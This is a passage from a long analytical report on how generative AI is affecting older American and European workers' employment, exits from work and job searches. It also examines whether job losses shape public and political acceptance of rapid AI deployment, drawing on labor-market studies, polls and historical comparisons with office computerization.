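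AI agents, the newest of these tools, can carry out a series of steps on their own, so a user can hand over a whole job instead of asking for help with part of it. A product manager in the study planned to start a company in which agents would handle customer support, testing and demonstrations while she concentrated on raising money. Word processors made typing faster but still needed someone at the keyboard, whereas an agent can remove the need for that person. In this respect, agents are more like the automation services that reduced older Dutch employees' earnings than the computer purchases that did not.

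### Whether experience gains value

The hopeful argument for older workers is that AI makes drafts and calculations easy to produce, so the ability to judge them becomes more valuable. Pizzinelli and Tavares support this argument with a measure of which jobs will still need a person in charge.

One measure of exposure to AI compares ten uses of the technology, such as recognizing images and understanding text, with the 52 human abilities that occupations require. A second score measures complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to assist a worker instead of replacing her. It rises with face-to-face contact, responsibility for errors, danger to health and safety, independent decisions and years of training, and also reflects the physical setting of the work. Legal assistants, lawyers and judges have similar exposure because they all read and write complicated documents. But complementarity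 is low for legal assistants and much higher for lawyers and judges, because clients and the public want a person to answer for the result.

Pizzinelli and Tavares expect AI to help occupations that score above the median on both exposure and complementarity, and to threaten those with high exposure but low complementarity. Using data on American men from 2010 to 2019, they found that those aged 55 and over were more likely than younger men with similar schooling to hold the jobs AI is expected to help. The same was true of women. These jobs pay more, require less physical effort and are easier to do from home, all of which might encourage people to work longer, but they are also more stressful.

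Pizzinelli and Tavares attribute the finding to promotion, since people move into responsible jobs as they get older, but retirement could explain some of it. If clerks stop working at 60 and managers at 66, managers will make up a larger share of the older workforce even if nobody gets promoted. The advantage is also much smaller for people without a degree, and older people are less likely to have one. In 2023, 47 percent of women aged 55 to 69 had a college degree, compared with 57 percent of those aged 25 to 34. The complementarity score also assumes that people will keep refusing to let AI make important decisions unsupervised, which Pizzinelli and Tavares expect to be true "at least in the short term."

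Nayak and colleagues' participants made the same argument about themselves. A financial consultant expected AI to take over budgeting, reporting and forecasting within five years, but not strategy. An illustrator who had moved into AI-assisted film said he could sketch a scene in moments and have AI render it, while someone who couldn't draw would spend a long time correcting the software's output. Nayak and colleagues suggest that long experience may protect people from relying too heavily on AI, which other researchers have reported among younger workers. But they interviewed no younger workers and didn't assess anyone's work, so their evidence is only what participants said about their own judgment.

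Other participants described AI supplying the expertise. The architect watched a colleague generate a complete architectural drawing from one simple prompt, and asked what would become of the hand sketching she had spent years learning. A freelance writer used to earn 4 or 5 cents a word, but younger writers using AI now offered to work for 1 cent. One client told him, "I don't care about the quality," and wouldn't pay for his judgment, though it may have been as good as ever.

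Even the lawyer with American clients is an ambiguous example. ChatGPT let her combine decades of experience with knowledge she didn't have. But it could equally help a younger American lawyer who knows the forms and lacks her experience.

Autor and Thompson's comparison of bookkeepers and inventory clerks suggests that how older workers fare depends on whether software takes over the simple part of a job or the skilled part. Generative AI can do either, depending on the occupation and on what customers will accept. An older worker gains if buyers can tell good work from adequate work and care about the difference. Lawyers and surgeons have many such buyers, but marketing writers have few.

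### Changing jobs late in a career

If AI does remove a job, the older worker's chances of finding another depend on conditions that have changed much less since the 1990s. Pizzinelli and Tavares calculated that from 2010 to 2019, before generative AI, 27 percent of unemployed college-educated American men aged 21 to 34 found a job in a typical month, compared with 18 percent of those aged 55 to 69. If those odds stay the same from month to month, the average search lasts 3.7 months for the younger men and 5.6 months for the older. After a year, about 2 percent of the younger men would still be looking, compared with 9 percent of the older.

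The true difference is probably larger, because men who have given up looking no longer count as unemployed. Among men without a degree, the age gap in finding work was smaller.

Older men were also less likely than younger or middle-aged men to change employer, industry or occupation in any given month. That isn't always a sign of difficulty, since a man at the top of his pay scale has little reason to move, and older men were less likely to become unemployed. But it leaves them with less practice at changing jobs when they have to.

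Employers' attitudes could make AI-related jobs especially hard for older workers to get. In a survey for *Age-proofing AI*, a report by the job-training nonprofit Generation, 90 percent of American hiring managers said they were likely to consider candidates under 35 for AI roles, but only 32 percent said the same of candidates over 60.

### Clerks with few ways to adapt

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combined exposure to AI with a measure of how well workers could cope if they lost their jobs. They call this adaptive capacity and calculate it for 356 occupations that cover 95.9 percent of the American workforce. It has four components:

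- typical savings, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts;
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones;
- how densely packed with jobs the places are where these workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation.

Each component becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the occupation is above or below average. The index is then

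average = (z_savings + z_skills + z_density − z_older) / 4

and an occupation's final score is its rank from 0 to 100. Suppose an occupation has average job density, is half a standard deviation below average on savings and on skills, and has an older workforce by one standard deviation. Its average is (−0.5 − 0.5 + 0 − 1)/4, or −0.5, and age accounts for half of that.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) found that workers more exposed to AI were usually better able to adapt to losing their jobs, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software development and financial analysis. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, were in the bottom quarter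 for capacity, and 86 percent of them are women.

Most of them are clerks or secretaries, including about 2.5 million general office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and 831,000 medical secretaries. They make up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many administrators.

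The 6.1 million total depends heavily on the cutoff. Office clerks are counted because they rank at 22, just below the cutoff of 25, while receptionists, at 30, are not. If office clerks had ranked at 26, the total would have been 3.6 million. The summary of the Manning and Aguirre chapter on the publisher's page gives 3.3 million instead. The concentration among clerks is more reliable than the count, since it appeared in most versions of the index that the researchers tried.

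These 6.1 million people are not all older workers. The index scores occupations, so a 28-year-old secretary gets the same score as a 61-year-old one. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects, one aged 30 with varied experience in San Francisco and the other aged 56 after a whole career at one small company. The second would find it much harder to move, but both get the same score. The index also weights its four components equally for simplicity, though one may matter far more than another, and it leaves out income, union membership and how routine the work is.

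The index may overstate older clerks' prospects, because its evidence comes from people who lost jobs while most similar jobs survived. A secretary in the 1980s whose firm no longer needed her could look for one that hadn't computerized yet. If AI reduces demand for secretaries, office clerks and receptionists in the same few years, then when a secretary loses her job, the jobs most like hers will be disappearing too, and having the skills for them will help her less than the index assumes.

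The index also doesn't measure whether someone can draw a pension. A secretary who loses her job at 56 is six years away from Social Security, while one who loses it at 62 can claim immediately, but both have the same score because they share an occupation.

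## What has happened to older workers' jobs since late 2022

By mid-2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, the number of older Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had not clearly fallen. Employers had instead hired fewer people in their twenties. Older workers in exposed occupations do seem slightly more likely to stop working than before, and people who lose an exposed job take longer than others to find a new one. Nobody has yet shown how much of this AI caused.

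### Fewer young recruits, about as many older workers

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, revised November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee compared occupations where AI's abilities grew a lot with occupations where they grew less. They had language models from three companies rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, first with the technology that existed before ChatGPT and then with chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. They used the Current Population Survey to compare the rise in each occupation's score with its change in employment between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, adjusting for workers' age, education, sex, race and region.

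The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in exposure. One standard deviation is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computer occupation. The plausible range is in brackets.

| Age | Number of workers | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −8% (−11 to −4) | 0.0 points (−0.6 to +0.5) |
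| 30–49 | +1% (−2 to +4) | +0.3 points (0.0 to +0.6) |
| 50–64 | −1% (−4 to +3) | +0.2 points (−0.2 to +0.6) |

The number of workers aged 50 to 64 hardly changed, though the data can't rule out a fall of 4 percent. Employment among under-30s fell but unemployment didn't rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer people and kept the ones they had. Dominski and colleagues found no such fall when they ran the same comparison on years before ChatGPT.

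The unemployment rate for college graduates rose by about half a percentage point, and by about as much in every age group, so some older professionals probably lost jobs in these occupations even though the total held up.

Office and administrative occupations account for 42 percent of the estimated fall in employment among the under-30s, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer occupations account for only 2 percent. If AI is the cause, it is reducing clerical work as computers did, but so far among people starting their careers rather than those nearing the end.

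Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found the same split by age in the records of ADP, a payroll company. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. After November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose 10 percent in the rest. The paper's headline figure of 19 percent is the gap between the two groups. If each had started with 100 young workers, the first would now have 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the second.

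Among workers aged 50 and over, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew 0.9 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. The margin of error is almost 6 points either way, so the difference is not evidence of a gap. By October 2026, the number of customer service representatives had fallen among people up to age 30 and grown in every older group, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates these figures monthly.

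Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures than at what they learn by doing a job for years. New graduates have mostly the first kind of knowledge. In the payroll records, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on the second kind, which gives some support to the hopeful argument from the previous section.

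They also used data from Anthropic on what people ask its chatbot, Claude, to do. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to Claude. In occupations where users mostly worked with it, employment of people aged 50 and over grew slightly faster, by 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use. But in the same calculation, heavier use of Claude overall was associated with 3.7 points less growth for the older group. With later data on Claude use, that estimate was larger but too imprecise to rely on. Older workers' jobs may therefore be less secure in some occupations than the averages suggest.

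Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim AI caused them. The gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9 when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Up to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a Census Bureau survey of the whole country. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the payroll sample than of the economy.

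Some researchers find that AI has had little effect on jobs at any age. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag that compared unemployment among more and less exposed workers, using five measures of exposure. Three measures showed no difference, and two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. Dominski and colleagues cite studies of Nordic government records that found little effect even on young workers. In the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, exposure was linked to falling employment only among younger workers, mainly because fewer people moved directly from outside the workforce into a job.

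### Longer searches after losing an exposed job

Employment totals show little about how people fare after a layoff. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of a biennial government survey of displaced workers. People who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while younger people took about three weeks longer.

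The figures divide workers only at age 35, so they don't show how people near retirement fared. They also count anyone whose old job had a high exposure score, even if the layoff happened because the employer ran out of money. The survey took place in January 2026, at most about a year after these layoffs, so "long-lasting" can only describe the earlier waves of technology that Goldman compared them with. For a clerk earning $40,000 a year, five weeks' pay is about $3,800, far less than she could lose by taking a lower-paid job.

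The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) uses the same survey but covers job loss for any reason, focusing on the 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost a job they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those aged 65 and over. All three figures had changed little in two years, so AI has not yet made it noticeably harder for displaced older workers in general to find work again. But among people of all ages who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier.

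### More people over 55 stopped working

Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, has the most direct evidence on whether older workers in exposed jobs are leaving work. He used the Current Population Survey to check whether people aged 55 and over who had a job were still working a year later. His 102,097 observations run from 2014 to 2026. He left out people whose year overlapped with the worst of the pandemic or with ChatGPT's launch, because he could not place them cleanly before or after those events.

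Workers near retirement are in jobs just as exposed to AI as those of mid-career workers. This comparison uses a score from researchers at Tufts University that rates each occupation's exposure from 0 to 100. The score combines how many of a job's tasks a language model could do in half the time, how many of the tasks suit machine learning, and how many of the required human abilities AI can imitate.

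Sanzenbacher estimated how exposure was related to leaving work before ChatGPT's release and how much that relationship changed afterward. He allowed for age, race, marriage, education, pay, part-time work and several other characteristics. The table shows the results in percentage points for an exposure score one standard deviation (18 points) higher.

| Situation a year later | Effect of exposure before ChatGPT | Change after ChatGPT |
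|---|---|---|
| Not working, for any reason | −0.55 | +0.50 |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Out of the labor force | −0.54 | +0.28 |
| Says they are retired | +0.11 | +0.02 |

Before ChatGPT was released, older people in jobs more exposed to AI were less likely to stop working than similar people in other jobs. Afterward, the two groups stopped working at about the same rate. Among 1,000 older workers in jobs one standard deviation more exposed, about five more would stop working each year than the earlier pattern implied.

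Sanzenbacher illustrates this with predicted exit rates for particular jobs. The yearly chance of stopping work barely changes for painters, from 13.5 to 13.7 percent. It rises from 9.9 to 12.1 percent for accountants, and from 8.7 to 11.1 percent for computer programmers, an increase of more than a quarter. These figures are model estimates, not counts of workers who left. The model estimates one relationship between exposure and exits for all jobs and applies it to each job's exposure score, so programmers show a large increase mainly because their score is high.

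The chart in his report uses a 10 percent significance level. That is a loose standard, since one in ten tests would pass it even if exposure had no effect. In a fuller table in the appendix, the increases in total exits and in unemployment also pass the usual 5 percent test, but the increase in people leaving the labor force passes neither test.

Sanzenbacher warns that cuts to government research spending may have hit exposed jobs especially hard, which would make AI's effect look too big. A boom in AI start-ups may also be creating exposed jobs, such as those in data science, which would make the effect look too small. In the Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, he says he likes the exposure score because it captures how much of a job AI can do efficiently, not only whether AI will replace the worker. But two of the score's three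 parts come from work published before ChatGPT, so it partly measures exposure to older kinds of AI.

The technology slump worries me more than any of these. Technology firms expanded quickly during the pandemic and began to shrink in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Dominski et al., 2026) dates the weakening to earlier that year. The five highest-scoring jobs on Sanzenbacher's list all involve data or code, and most of the slump falls in his "after" period. He also has no younger comparison group, so if firms were laying off programmers of every age, his method would still show older programmers leaving more often.

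### How both findings can be true

The number of older people in an occupation changes like this:

workers now = workers before + people who joined − people who left

Payroll totals show the net change in employment but not the hiring and departures behind it. Employment of 24-year-olds can fall without layoffs if firms stop recruiting, because young workers depend on being hired. Among workers aged 50 and over, employment can hold steady even as more of them leave, as long as firms hire other experienced people or more 49-year-olds turn 50 and stay.

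Sanzenbacher's effect is also too small to show up in the other studies. Half a percentage point a year comes to about 1.5 workers in every 100 over three years, if nobody replaces them. Dominski and colleagues' plausible range for workers aged 50 to 64 runs from a fall of 4 percent to a rise of 3 percent, which includes a loss of 1.5 percent. The two studies use different exposure scores, but they are similar enough to show that their results don't conflict.

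Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022 the rate at which people leave their employers had fallen at every age, in exposed and unexposed occupations alike. More older workers could still be stopping work, because some people who leave an employer move to another one, and those moves can fall by more than exits from work rise. Suppose that in a normal year 12 of 100 older accountants leave their firm, of whom five go to another firm and seven stop working. When firms are hiring less, perhaps only 10 leave, but two find another job and eight stop working.

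Firms that are hiring still seem to want experienced people. Dominski and colleagues found more full-time jobs for graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that starting pay rose modestly faster for older recruits in exposed jobs than for those in other jobs. This is encouraging for a 45-year-old accountant, but less so for a 60-year-old who has lost her job, because a firm looking for experience can hire the 45-year-old instead.

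### Stories about retiring to avoid AI

Several news stories in 2026 described older people who retired because they didn't want to learn AI. In one that Newswav republished, a worker explained, "I'll let the younger guys do this." Rogelberg (2026), in *More tech workers are retiring early*, quotes a retirement expert on how much effort it takes tech workers to learn a new technology, which fits the payback formula.

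These people may well be describing their reasons accurately, but reporters look for people who fit the story. A 63-year-old who had planned to retire at 64 might mention AI because it was the final reason to leave, and reporters are less likely to interview a 63-year-old who learned to use it and stayed. The Newswav story also reports that the share of Americans over 55 in the workforce reached a record low in March. That share can fall without anyone retiring early, because as the large postwar generation moves into its seventies, more of the over-55s are well past retirement age.

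Headlines have blurred the difference between stopping work and retiring. Diamant (2026) reported Sanzenbacher's results under the title *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds*, and the Center for Retirement Research gave Sanzenbacher's own post a similar title. But the study found almost no change in the number of people who said they had retired. Its margin of error is about 0.4 points in either direction, so the headlines may turn out to be right, but this study doesn't support them.

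Buyouts are also hard to interpret. A company that pays older staff to leave while it spends heavily on AI might be replacing them, cutting its payroll to pay for the spending, or reversing its pandemic hiring. Some of the people who accept would have left within a year anyway. The Current Population Survey shows whether people who take buyouts look for another job, but not whether AI contributed to their leaving.

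Employers' own explanations for job cuts have a similar problem. They cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21 percent of the total, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Lichtenberg reports. But an employer with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because AI has made it more efficient.

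### Looking for work, where earlier workers gave up

Hudomiet and Willis found that older workers in occupations with a computer skills gap mostly left the labor force without looking for another job. Sanzenbacher's clearest result so far, by contrast, is a rise in unemployment. If older people are now losing jobs and searching for new ones, they need different help from people who choose to stop working.

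Sanzenbacher's estimates for unemployment and for leaving the labor force are the same size, 0.28 points each, so the contrast between them is weaker than it looks. The standard errors in his appendix put the plausible range at roughly 0 to 0.4 points for unemployment and −0.1 to 0.7 for leaving the labor force. Only the unemployment estimate is statistically significant, because few older workers are unemployed at any time, which makes a small change easier to detect. The increase in people leaving the labor force could be just as large, or larger. If it is real, most of these people don't call themselves retired, so they may be ill, caring for someone or too discouraged to look for work.

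There are still good reasons to expect more unemployment this time. Many of the most exposed older workers are graduates in well-paid jobs, who may have expected to work into their late sixties and have more to gain from another job than a typist did in 1990. Retiring early also costs more. Claiming Social Security at 62 cuts the monthly benefit by 30 percent for someone born in 1960 or later, compared with 20 percent for someone born in 1931, and fewer private employers now offer the kind of pension that made early-retirement offers attractive. With firms hiring slowly, someone who loses a job is also more likely to still be looking for work when surveyed again a year later.

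The official displacement figures fit this explanation. Of men aged 55 to 64 who had lost a long-held job, 19.6 percent were out of the labor force in January 2026, down 17 points from two years earlier. But the survey includes few such men, so the drop may be partly chance, and the figures cover every kind of job loss.

The two studies may also be measuring different things. Hudomiet and Willis's estimates concern people who may not have learned to use a computer, whereas Sanzenbacher measured how much of a job AI could do, whether or not the worker had learned to use it. People who haven't learned a new tool may decide to stop working, while people whose employer needs fewer workers get laid off and look for another job. Unemployment has risen among graduates of every age, which suggests layoffs more than a reluctance to learn.

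Researchers could test much of this with existing data. Running Sanzenbacher's comparison on workers aged 40 to 49 would show whether the extra exits are specific to older workers or affected everyone in exposed jobs. The Current Population Survey also records whether unemployed people lost their job or quit, which would help distinguish people who were laid off from those who left to avoid AI. Following people for longer would show whether the unemployed eventually stop looking for work. The Health and Retirement Study would allow that, and also records people's pensions and when they expect to retire.

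The hardest test requires data on AI use by age and occupation, linked to what later happened to the same people. If the older workers leaving work are mostly those who don't use AI, while their younger colleagues do, the skills gap seen with computers is recurring and training might help. If older workers who use AI every day lose their jobs as often as those who don't, the problem is falling demand for the work, and learning to use AI would not have prevented the losses.

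## Whether the public will accept rapid deployment if older workers lose out

Losses at work lead to opposition to a technology only if enough people lose and they blame the technology instead of a manager, a recession or foreign competition. They must then act, for example by striking, campaigning or changing their vote, and compensation must fail to satisfy them. Office computerization rarely met many of these conditions. Computers pushed out relatively few older workers in any one year, and most of those did not look for another job.

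### What the clerks of the 1980s campaigned for

The best-known campaign came from 9to5, which clerical workers founded in Boston in 1973 and later built into a national association of working women. It first campaigned for better pay, promotion and respect. When computer terminals spread through offices in the early 1980s, its members took up eyestrain, sore wrists, fears about radiation, and software that counted a typist's keystrokes. They wanted a say in how employers used computers, and did not try to keep them out of offices.

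In 1988 Suffolk County, New York, passed a law that made larger employers give screen workers regular breaks and adjustable furniture and help pay for their eye care, but a judge struck it down the next year. San Francisco passed a similar ordinance in 1990, which a judge struck down in 1992. European clerks fared better under a 1990 European Community directive, which obliged employers in every member state to check screen workstations for risks, build breaks or changes of activity into the day, and offer eye tests.

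All of these rules were about working at a screen. They might provide an older worker with a better chair and an eye test, but they didn't protect her job if she couldn't manage the new system.

In 1974 the union of New York's newspaper typesetters let publishers automate typesetting in return for guaranteed work for life. The typesetters could stop a newspaper by walking out, whereas most American clerks had no union.

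### Why so few people resisted

Computers spread slowly, so clerks across the country never all had the same grievance in the same year. For some time, a clerk who hated the system at one firm could find another firm that hadn't installed one. But the compositors faced machines that could replace their whole trade at a handful of employers. That fits the idea that slow change prevented unrest, but the compositors also had a strong union, so it is unclear from their case whether speed or organization made the difference.

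Growth in office work also helped, though Autor and Dorn's figures suggest it mostly helped the young. Growth is therefore a better explanation for why younger colleagues didn't join a protest than for why older clerks didn't start one.

Retirement probably did more than either. The political scientists Thomas Kurer and Bruno Palier, writing for the LSE, say that routine jobs in Europe often vanish through "natural turnover", as people leave and firms don't replace them, and that only a minority of routine workers end up unemployed. A clerk who left at 60 with a pension or an early-retirement payment had an income and no longer had a workplace to organize in. But retired people still vote, so pensions explain the lack of strikes better than they explain the lack of a political reaction.

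All this happened in the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed. If pensions did prevent a public backlash, they are less able to do so now, because Finland and the United States have both made it harder to retire early.

### Blaming something else

People who lose a job to technology often blame something else. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, cite survey evidence that people want protection from foreign trade even when asked about layoffs caused by new technology. They also cite a psychology experiment in which participants chose to lay off more immigrant workers when the stated reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

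In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, a study of British workers, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) add that a new technology can change votes even if voters don't think about it. A worker whose pay stagnates may just feel dissatisfied and turn against the government. British parties did little to help voters connect stagnant pay with digital technology, which their manifestos barely mentioned.

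A clerk who lost her job to a claims system in 1991 could have blamed the recession, a merger or a new manager, and she might have been partly right. AI is harder to overlook because employers now cite it for many of the job cuts they announce, which encourages people to blame it whether or not it was responsible. Seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs in a March poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

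### Factory robots and the radical right

The strongest evidence that people change their votes when technology leaves them worse off comes from factories. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

They could not simply look at each voter's current job, because robots might already have changed it. A man who would once have worked in a car plant may now deliver parcels, and his current occupation would hide what automation had cost him. So they estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots came. In outline, exposure is

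exposure = (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …) × R

where p is the chance that someone like this voter would have held a given job in the older labor market, a is how easily machines can do that job, and R is the pace at which the country was adopting robots. Suppose a man would have had a 30 percent chance of assembly work, with an automation score of 0.8, and a 70 percent chance of driving, with a score of 0.2. The part in brackets is 0.24 + 0.14, or 0.38. It then counts for more in a country that is installing robots quickly.

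A voter more exposed than three quarters of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than a voter more exposed than only one quarter, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers work. This is a large gap, since average support for these parties was about 5 percent. In the north of France in 2002, where exposure was especially uneven, the gap between the most and least exposed reached 6.5 points.

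The result held when Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigration, traditional values and the effects of globalization. The measure still depends heavily on a person's age, sex, education and region. If some other change in the same years also pushed less educated men toward the radical right, most strongly where robots were spreading, its effect would be hard to separate from the effect of robots.

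The 2019 version of the research found that exposed voters did not shift to left-wing parties, although those parties usually promise more help. If anything, the mainstream left lost support. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer believed promises of compensation, especially after the financial crisis, and that unions had become too weak to connect workers to the left. In later work on 15 countries, Anelli and other economists found that robots had reduced union membership by shifting jobs from heavily unionized industries to less unionized ones.

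None of this describes clerks. In Britain in 2017, more than 90 percent of industrial robots were in manufacturing.

### Routine workers who kept their jobs

Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, is more relevant to offices because his routine workers include clerical staff as well as factory workers. Together they make up 25 to 30 percent of the workforce in rich democracies. He compared routine workers who took different paths, using surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain that follow the same people over time. He weighted respondents so that those who left routine work and those who stayed had similar histories.

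Kurer found that right-wing populist parties gained support from people who felt they were losing social status. Losing a job or becoming poor did not have that effect. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Kurer reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether for a better job or a worse one.

On this account, the clerks most likely to turn to a populist party are still employed. They have seen analysts in their offices promoted and the typing pool disappear, and they expect to lose their own jobs next. Layoff counts would not include them.

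Other British evidence is less supportive. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis that routine workers became more authoritarian, using a survey that followed the same people from 1991 to 2008, and found no significant change. People can switch parties without changing their basic values, so this does not directly contradict Kurer's result. But Kurer's explanation depends on feelings about status, which are hard to measure, and his data combine shop-floor and office workers.

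### The people who gained from office technology

Gallego and colleagues studied the technology closest to office computerization. They calculated the value of computers, software and communications equipment per worker in 32 British industries from 1997 to 2017, and matched it to yearly interviews with 61,071 people aged 18 to 64. They compared each person's answers only with her own answers from other years in the same industry, which removes fixed differences between people such as bankers and cleaners.

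The table shows what happened when an industry's digital equipment rose by £1,000 per worker. Pupils take GCSE exams at about 16 and A-level exams at about 18. "None clear" marks estimates too close to zero to count as an effect.

| Highest qualification | Hourly pay after tax | Support for the Conservatives | Support for the party in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | +35p | +0.6 points | +1.5 points |
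| Other higher qualification | +19p | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| A-levels | +5p | +0.6 points | +1.3 points |
| GCSEs | None clear | None clear | +0.7 points |
| Other qualifications | −14p | None clear | None clear |
| No qualifications | −19p | −0.6 points | None clear |

Better-educated workers earned more and became more likely to vote and to back the government of the day. Workers with A-levels or more made up about 61 percent of the sample in 2015, while the clear losers made up about 20 percent. Support for the UK Independence Party, a right-wing populist party, seems to have grown among people with no qualifications. That group was only about 4 percent of the sample, though, and the estimate is very imprecise.

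Gallego and colleagues repeated the analysis with other kinds of investment to check that digital equipment wasn't simply a sign of a thriving industry, and found no effect on pay or votes. They also used American investment in the same industries as an instrument, and the estimated effects were larger. Most of the political effect dates from after 2010, when the Conservatives led the government, so it is hard to separate support for the government from support for the Conservatives.

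The effects are small. With each group weighted by its size, an extra £1,000 per worker in every industry would have raised Conservative support among workers by about 0.3 points. Small shifts can add up over twenty years, but these do not resemble the reaction to robots.

The study also leaves out people who had stopped working and anyone aged 65 or over. A 60-year-old secretary who retired because of a new system would not be counted among those who lost out. The finding that most workers were content is therefore probably right for people who stayed in work, but too positive for older workers as a group.

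Generative AI could upset this balance, because the contented group in Britain consisted of graduates and other well-qualified people. In the United States, unemployment among graduates in exposed occupations has already risen slightly. If graduates decide they are losing out, rapid deployment will lack the quiet support they gave computers.

### Whether compensation changes minds

Compensation should help if people object to losing money. The 2019 paper by Anelli and colleagues cites two studies in which workers at risk of automation wanted the government to do more to reduce inequality. But those workers did not vote accordingly, and Kurer doubts that they would. He argues that traditional welfare policy may not be an effective remedy if the grievance is about social standing. Kurer and Palier make the same point about a general expansion of social security, and add that populist parties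 win over anxious routine workers while offering them almost no concrete policies.

*Labour market policies and support for populist radical right parties* describes a contrary 2019 finding by the political scientist Jane Gingrich, that workers in automatable occupations were more likely to vote for the populist right where public services were more generous. The paper objects that her measure groups together workers whose fortunes differed, including some who were doing well. Countries with generous services also differ in many other ways, so the finding is weak evidence that generous services increase support for the populist right.

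These studies measure votes for parties, not support for a technology. Someone can vote for a populist because of immigration and still welcome a better computer. The studies also concern welfare spending in general, and a payment designed for people who lose jobs to AI might be better received. American wage insurance improved earnings, but that research did not measure political attitudes. It is still unknown whether compensation would make the public more willing to accept AI.

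### Opinion by age in 2026

Americans of all ages think AI is moving quickly, and most think it is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent called the pace too fast, about a quarter called it right and 8 percent called it too slow. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults thought the government should make protecting American workers a high priority.

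Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that adults under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI development than those aged 60 or over. A 62-year-old Republican said "the speed doesn't really bother me", but a 58-year-old truck driver said his main fear was that AI would take jobs, including his own.

The Federal Reserve's household survey supports the same conclusion. According to Moneywise's *Workers over 60 are the least worried AI will take their jobs*, 14 percent of workers aged 60 and over were concerned about losing their job to AI, compared with 24 percent of those aged 30 to 44 and 23 percent of those aged 18 to 29. Workers in their fifties may be more worried. A survey in AARP's *Is AI Causing More Early Retirements?* found that 24 percent of workers aged 50 and over saw AI as a threat to their line of work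 and 19 percent saw it as an opportunity. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and a bookkeeper can think AI threatens her line of work but still expect to retire before it affects her own job.

Other polls disagree about which age group is more critical, and much depends on the question:

- Asked whether AI does more harm than good, 47 percent of adults under 30 agreed, up from 36 percent a year earlier, according to Gallup (2026). That was the largest rise in any age group. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, likewise reports that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.
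- Asked about pace by YouGov (2026), 28 percent of adults under 45 called it about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. A Fox News poll also found voters aged 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to think people were adopting AI too fast.
- Asked to choose between careful development and racing ahead of countries like China, voters under 30 leaned further toward a slower pace than voters aged 65 and over, in another Fox News poll. Mentioning China may have mattered, since Republicans care more about competing with it and older voters lean Republican.

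### Less afraid, but still opposed

People over 60 worry little about losing their own jobs to AI mostly because they have few years left to work. Suppose every worker has a 2 percent chance of losing her job to AI in any year. A 62-year-old who plans to stop at 65 has about a 6 percent chance of losing her job to AI before she retires, while a 30-year-old who plans to work another 35 years has about a 51 percent chance. The older worker is right to worry less, even though both face the same risk this year.

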